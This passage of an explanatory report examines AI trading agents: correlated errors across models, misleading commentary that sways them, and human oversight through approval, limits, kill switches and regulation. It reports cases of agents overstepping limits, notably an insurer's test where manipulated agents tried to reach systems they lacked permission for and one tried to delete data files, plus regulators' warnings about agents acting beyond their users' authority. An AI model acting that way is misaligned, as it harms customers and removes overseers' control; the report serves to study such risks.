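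The agent would correctly identify 19 of the 20 companies that had a large fall. It would also misread the figures of 49 others, and about 10 of these would wrongly appear to have had one. Only 19 of the roughly 29 companies it sells would meet the condition, so p, the chance that a sale is justified, is about 66%, even though the agent's accuracy is 95%. The acceptable loss on a mistaken sale drops from 19 times the gain on a correct one to about twice that gain. Planted news makes this worse, because its author chooses a claim that will make people trade.

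An agent may read a figure correctly and still earn nothing by trading on it. If other investors read the same announcement a minute earlier, the price may already reflect it, and then g is close to zero. Tests of retrieval accuracy don't measure whether the price has already adjusted.

### How similar agents could trade alike

The calculation so far assumes that each agent trades alone, but many customers' agents may use the same few models and read the same pages. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 100 shares in a company, and each has a 10% chance of misreading its results and selling. If their errors are independent, about 100 agents sell, for a total of about 10,000 shares. If the agents always err together, there is a 90% chance that none of them sells and a 10% chance that they sell all 100,000 shares at once. The average number of shares sold is the same, but when the shared error occurs,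 the market has to absorb about ten times as many shares as it would if the errors were independent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* expresses this as a formula. It considers the part of each agent's trading that isn't a response to the gap between the price and fair value. If this part has variance σ² for one agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then for the average of N agents the variance is

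(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ² / N towards zero but leaves ρσ², the variance from correlated errors, unchanged. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Adding more models could not reduce this below 0.010, whereas independent errors would cancel out almost completely.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. This result is less certain than its statistics suggest, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

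In the forecasting experiments in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.679, so ten agents were only about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. With different models, the correlation fell to 0.396, but ten agents were still only about as informative as 2.2 independent forecasters. An investor who asks several agents for a second opinion therefore gets much less reassurance than the same number of independent forecasters would provide.

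Agents that act alike can also make market prices more accurate. In the simulated market from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, language models bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high, which countered other traders' errors.

This changed when every agent read the misleading commentary described earlier. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, then moved the price towards fair value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary. The damage grew as language models made up more of the market. These agents couldn't look anything up, and each simulated market used only one model, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

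According to The Straits Times, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University studied nearly one million fund holdings and found that real portfolios had also become more similar as AI use spread, especially at firms that used it more. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because funds that adopt new technology early may share other habits. The holdings also reflect the use of every kind of AI, including tools that don't place orders.

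In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She considered the danger greater if the agents' objectives drift from their original goals.

The Bank of England is studying this with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The BIS plans a report that will also cover such behaviour under stress, but the project's page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the project as ongoing and gives no results.

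### Evidence that agents may differ

Other experiments give less reason to expect herding. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding study and found that language models relied more on their private information and followed the crowd less than the human professionals in the original. But agents that never look at each other's trades can still make the same trade because they read the same page.

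In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor that had to decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound, while language models never withdrew when the investments were sound. When the investments were of middling quality, the language models' decisions varied, which makes a simultaneous rush to sell less likely but also makes the outcome harder for a regulator to predict.

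*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) is the most direct test of mixing models. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from small, older models in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. After a company announced that it would issue new shares, markets with only Mistral agents produced only buy orders, and markets with only Qwen agents produced only sell orders. When all three families traded together, the orders were all buys or all sells in only 4 of 30 runs.

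The protection depended on the announcement's wording. For the share issue, a different wording raised Qwen's share of the orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61, but these changes offset each other, so the balance between buying and selling hardly moved. When a company announced layoffs, however, replacing a factual text with an explanatory one raised the share of opportunities on which Mistral agents traded from 14.0% to 74.7%, and all the agents together went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

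Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts. Net buying fell in all six, and fell again when they repeated the test with different wording. In most cases, the three families' responses reinforced each other. The simulations do not measure how far such orders would move a real price, but they suggest that using several models is no guarantee against one-sided trading.

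## What human approval and limits can catch

Customers bear the losses when their agents trade badly, so they need a way to catch or limit errors. A person can oversee an agent by checking its research before anyone uses it, approving each action, setting limits in advance, or watching the agent work and stopping it if something goes wrong.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | False figure | Unwanted action | Large loss |
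|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the research | Yes, if the reviewer compares the figure with its source | No, because the agent can still send the wrong order | Only if the loss would start with a wrong figure |
| Approving each action | Rarely, because the request may not contain the figure | Yes, if the request states exactly what will happen | Yes, if the person notices the amount |
| Setting limits in advance | No | Only if the action exceeds a limit | Yes, down to the limit |
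| Watching, with the power to stop | Rarely | Only if the action takes time or the agent repeats it | Only the part that has not happened yet |

In the earlier example, a user owns 100 shares and wants to sell half of them if revenue fell. If the agent orders the sale of all 100, anyone reading the approval request could notice the error. A limit of 50 shares per order would block the sale without anyone reviewing it. A person who only monitors the account would probably see the sale only after it had gone through.

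The false revenue figure of $540 million is harder to catch because it led the agent to keep all the shares, so the agent would never have asked for approval. Approval can stop a bad trade, but it can't reveal one the agent failed to propose. Only somebody who checked the revenue figure would find this error.

Approval could have prevented the Lobstar Wilde transfer if the request had given the value of the tokens, since the developer expected payments of a few hundred dollars. A limit of $500 per transfer would also have prevented it, even while he was asleep. Watching the agent would not have helped, because it sent everything in one irreversible step.

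### Why a person may approve a bad trade

A person who approves every trade will catch errors only if they see the evidence, have time to judge it, can compare it with a source independent of the agent, and still pay attention after many correct requests.

An ordinary order form shows the share, the quantity and the price. The user can check whether the order matches the decision, but not whether the decision rests on a correct figure. A more useful approval request would include the reason for the order and its source. For example, a proposal to sell 50 shares because quarterly revenue fell from $520 million to $500 million would include the row of the results table with both numbers.

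Reviewing each request takes too long if the agent trades often. Thirty requests a day at four minutes each would take two hours, and the price may move while the user reads. But a slow review also allows time for a false report to be denied, as the tariff headline was.

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with the help of either a language model's explanation or passages from a search engine. Those given explanations worked faster than those given passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Opening the agent's link is better than reading only its summary, but the agent also chose that page. To check independently, the reviewer has to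 find the company's filing without the agent's help.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The software showed 711 warnings in a pop-up that the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it, according to the UK regulators that fined the bank in 2024. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows that a click on "confirm" may not mean the person has read the warnings.

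If each of the four conditions held for 80% of bad trades, independently of the others, approval would catch only about 41% of them (0.8^4). In practice the conditions are probably linked, because someone in a hurry is less likely to open the evidence.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Citations can make people trust an answer without helping them judge it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This suggests that links help mainly the people who open them, though the study measured trust and not whether people found errors.

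Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself. In this experiment, where sources helped, participants had a question to answer and a reason to look at the sources.

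Highlighting doubtful passages also helps people catch errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research consumer products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those using the model were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but they often accepted its errors. When the researchers coloured passages according to the model's confidence, people found many more of the errors and made better decisions. This works only for errors where the model's confidence is low, so a figure copied accurately from the wrong quarter could still be marked as high-confidence.

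Professional experience is not enough to prevent such mistakes. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. In one task, the consultants used a company's financial data and interview notes to recommend which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4, the model they provided, would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used it.

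Auditors can also trust AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. A reviewer who distrusts AI in general may therefore reject a correct warning, which is no better than accepting a false figure.

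These experiments support giving reviewers sources and marking uncertain passages, but none measured how often investors catch a false figure before an agent trades on it. The consultants also used a model that is now several generations old. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, which may make the remaining ones harder for people to notice.

### Attention after many correct requests

People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

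If the same rates applied to trades, a user who received 1,000 requests from an agent with a 1% error rate would approve three of the ten bad ones. With an agent that was wrong half the time, the user would approve 35 of the 500 bad ones. The better agent is much safer overall, but the user catches a smaller share of its errors than you would expect from a test with many errors. Approving trades is quite different from searching pictures, so the exact rates may not carry over.

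The best usage data comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that the users were careless.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may suit programming, where a user can usually restore the previous version of a file, but it is riskier in trading, where a user cannot take back a completed order.

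A firm can measure how carefully reviewers check an agent's requests by occasionally inserting one it knows to be wrong. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into luggage scans. If a reviewer rejects 12 of 20 planted errors, the firm can estimate that review catches about 60% of such errors, which it could not learn from the approval rate. The planted requests must not reach the broker, and they should look like the agent's real mistakes.

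### The cost of checking a report

Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 figures, two of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check ten. If the reviewer chooses at random, the probability of missing both errors is

(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 870 / 1,560, or about 56%

If two of 40 figures are wrong and a reviewer checks 10 at random, the chance of missing both errors is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%. The chance of finding both is about 6%. The reviewer would need to check 27 figures for a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and 38 for a 90% chance of finding both.

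The odds are different if the reviewer cares only about the figures the decision depends on. Suppose there are eight of these, and all figures in the report are equally likely to be wrong.

| What the reviewer checks | Chance of missing both errors | Chance that a wrong figure still drives the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 36% |
| Ten figures at random | 56% | 28% |
| The eight that drive the decision | 64% | 0% |
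| All 40 | 0% | 0% |

Checking the eight chosen figures takes less work than checking ten at random and fully protects the decision, although it is slightly worse at finding errors in the report overall. Anyone who later uses the report for another decision would have to check again.

The zeros in the table are correct only if the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only 80% of the errors in the figures checked, the chance that the decision is based on a wrong figure is about 8% with the chosen figures and 30% with the random ones. At $3 of working time per figure, checking the chosen figures costs $24 and is worthwhile if acting on a wrong figure would cost more than about $84. Checking the random figures costs $30 and is worthwhile only if that mistake would cost more than about $450.

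To find the figures that matter, the reviewer can change each one by a plausible amount and see whether the decision changes. The user's sale depends on whether revenue was above or below $520 million, so both revenue figures need checking, but the number of employees doesn't. The reviewer should personally choose which figures to check, because an agent that has misunderstood the question may also misjudge which ones matter.

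Checking the figures in a report does not reveal that one is missing, such as the fourth quarter omitted in the question about Meta's advertising revenue.

### Limits set by brokers and exchanges

Limits work even when nobody is watching, and brokers and exchanges can enforce them outside the agent's control. A prompt instruction to spend no more than $1,000 is weaker, because the agent may forget or misread the instruction.

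- **Order size.** The broker rejects orders above a certain number of shares or dollars. A limit of $1,000 per order still lets an agent place 20 orders, so the account also needs a limit per day.
- **Price bands.** US exchanges do not allow trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge.
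- **Separate accounts.** As with Robinhood's product, the agent can't reach the customer's other savings.
- **Stop mechanisms.** A kill switch blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting, but it doesn't reverse completed trades.

The price bands came into use after the United Airlines hoax of 2008, when the airline's shares fell from about $12 to $3. The bands would have paused trading long before the price reached $3, but the fall could have resumed after each pause if investors still believed the story.

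A stop-loss order may cause a loss by selling after a false report lowers the price, and it doesn't guarantee the sale price. If a share closes at $100 and opens at $70 the next morning, an order with a stop at $90 will sell at about $70.

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into a separate account and limits the agent's purchases to $2,000 a day. The agent misreads a figure in a company's results and buys $2,000 of its shares, which then fall by 30%. The customer loses $600 instead of the $1,500 they would have lost if the agent had spent the whole $5,000. But the agent still has the wrong figure, and may use it to buy another $2,000 of shares the next day.

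US law requires brokers to apply some limits. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and apparent duplicates. The broker must generally manage these controls itself and review them every year.

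Losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, show why automatic blocks matter. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent its staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault. The staff could have stopped the software, but they didn't recognise the warning, and nobody acted on it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

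The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require investment firms to test their algorithms, block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

### Whether the limits reach a customer's own agent

In the United States, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to apply controls to the orders they send to an exchange, including those from a private customer's agent. The rule puts no duty on the customer, and its limits protect the market and the broker more than the customer's savings. An order for $5,000 of ordinary shares would pass even if the agent had misread the company's revenue, because the order's price and size would look normal.

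RTS 6 puts its duties on investment firms, so a private customer who trades with personal savings normally doesn't have to test the agent or build a kill switch. A broker that gives customers direct electronic access to an exchange must control their orders, but it is less clear whether this duty applies when a customer's agent merely operates the broker's app. European exchanges also apply their own controls to every order, whoever sends it.

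Private customers are fairly well protected against absurd orders but have hardly any protection against a plausible order based on a false figure. Brokers choose whether to offer limits that fit a customer's own finances, such as separate accounts and maximum trade sizes, and these help only if the customer uses them.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked for comments on 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. The FSB's draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a menu, not an international standard. The tenth practice is to match human oversight to each use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, and the draft lists six common forms of oversight.

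| Name in the draft | What it means |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision, for example on a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Software helps people monitor AI, for example by sending them alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its boundaries |
| Kill switch | A person can halt or restrict the AI |
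| Contestability | People can appeal against a result, such as a refused loan |

For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB suggests in its draft that one or two people approve transactions above a value each firm chooses. It also suggests that firms restrict agents' direct access to payment systems and keep a record of the agents' transactions.

An approval threshold, like a limit on order size, needs a cap on the daily total as well. If a firm requires approval only for trades above $10,000, an agent can make 20 trades of $9,000 each and move $180,000 without human approval.

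The FSB recognises that approval can become a formality. In its draft, it says reviewers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and recommends rewarding them for the quality of their decisions. It also wants firms to investigate people who always approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the usage data above suggests it may have an innocent explanation.

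Approving every decision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, according to the Board's draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. The draft therefore leans towards having people set boundaries while other AI systems monitor the steps and alert them. This saves time, but the monitoring system may miss the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model or read the same page.

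The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

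A good record is a weaker reason to trust an agent than an employee, because an agent that has done a task well a hundred times can still fail on a slightly different page. The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), points out that agents may also behave differently when they get new tools or prompts. A firm that relaxes its approval rules after a good record should therefore tighten them again when it changes the model or its tools.

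The practices remain voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises the final report, which includes a case study of a large life insurer that tested its agents before relying on them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Limiting an agent's access protects against this better than requiring approval for its trades, because the agent can do such damage without proposing a trade.

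### Regulators' positions and industry objections

At a conference in October 2026, Steve Randich, chief information officer of the US brokerage regulator FINRA, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (reported in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). He also said that firms need people who are accountable for the results, and that this will matter more as AI becomes more autonomous.

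FINRA has also named specific risks, including agents that act without meaningful human validation or beyond their user's authority, and chains of decisions that are hard to reconstruct afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*. In its guidance *GenAI*, FINRA suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. It leaves these decisions to firms and does not set a minimum level of approval.

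The SEC has said less about agents that trade for private customers. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent it questions in June and were also concerned about investor protection and market integrity (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). In October the SEC announced that it would examine financial firms' use of AI, but the stated aim was to protect them against cyberattacks (Corso, 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*). That protection would not necessarily stop an agent from trading on last year's revenue.

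In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on general principles. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and its Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. The FCA calls this approach critical to keeping pace with AI. In July 2026 it published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of AI in retail finance that describes how people's role changes as AI becomes more autonomous.

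At one stage, the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the next, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person only monitors it. In *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the law firm TLT points out that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI moves from the first stage to the second, especially when firms depend on outside models and agents. An executive may be responsible for a firm's approval process, but a customer who connects a personal agent has no such executive to turn to.

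The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In March 2025 it warned private investors not to rely only on public AI tools, which may use inaccurate or outdated information. Both statements came before US brokers introduced their agent products in 2026, and neither covers when an agent should need approval for a trade.

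Financial firms mostly accept the need for oversight but resist detailed rules. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, broadly agreed with the draft's description of the risks but asked that its practices and case studies not become prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks and other financial firms, also supported the draft and favoured rules that focus on outcomes, don't single out a technology and are proportionate to the risk.

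The industry has a reasonable objection to fixed approval thresholds, since $10,000 would be too high for a household with $12,000 in savings and far too low for a bank that trades billions every day. But if each firm chooses its own threshold, it can set one so high that its agents almost never need approval. A supervisor could let the firm choose the threshold but require it to show how many known errors its reviewers catch at that level.
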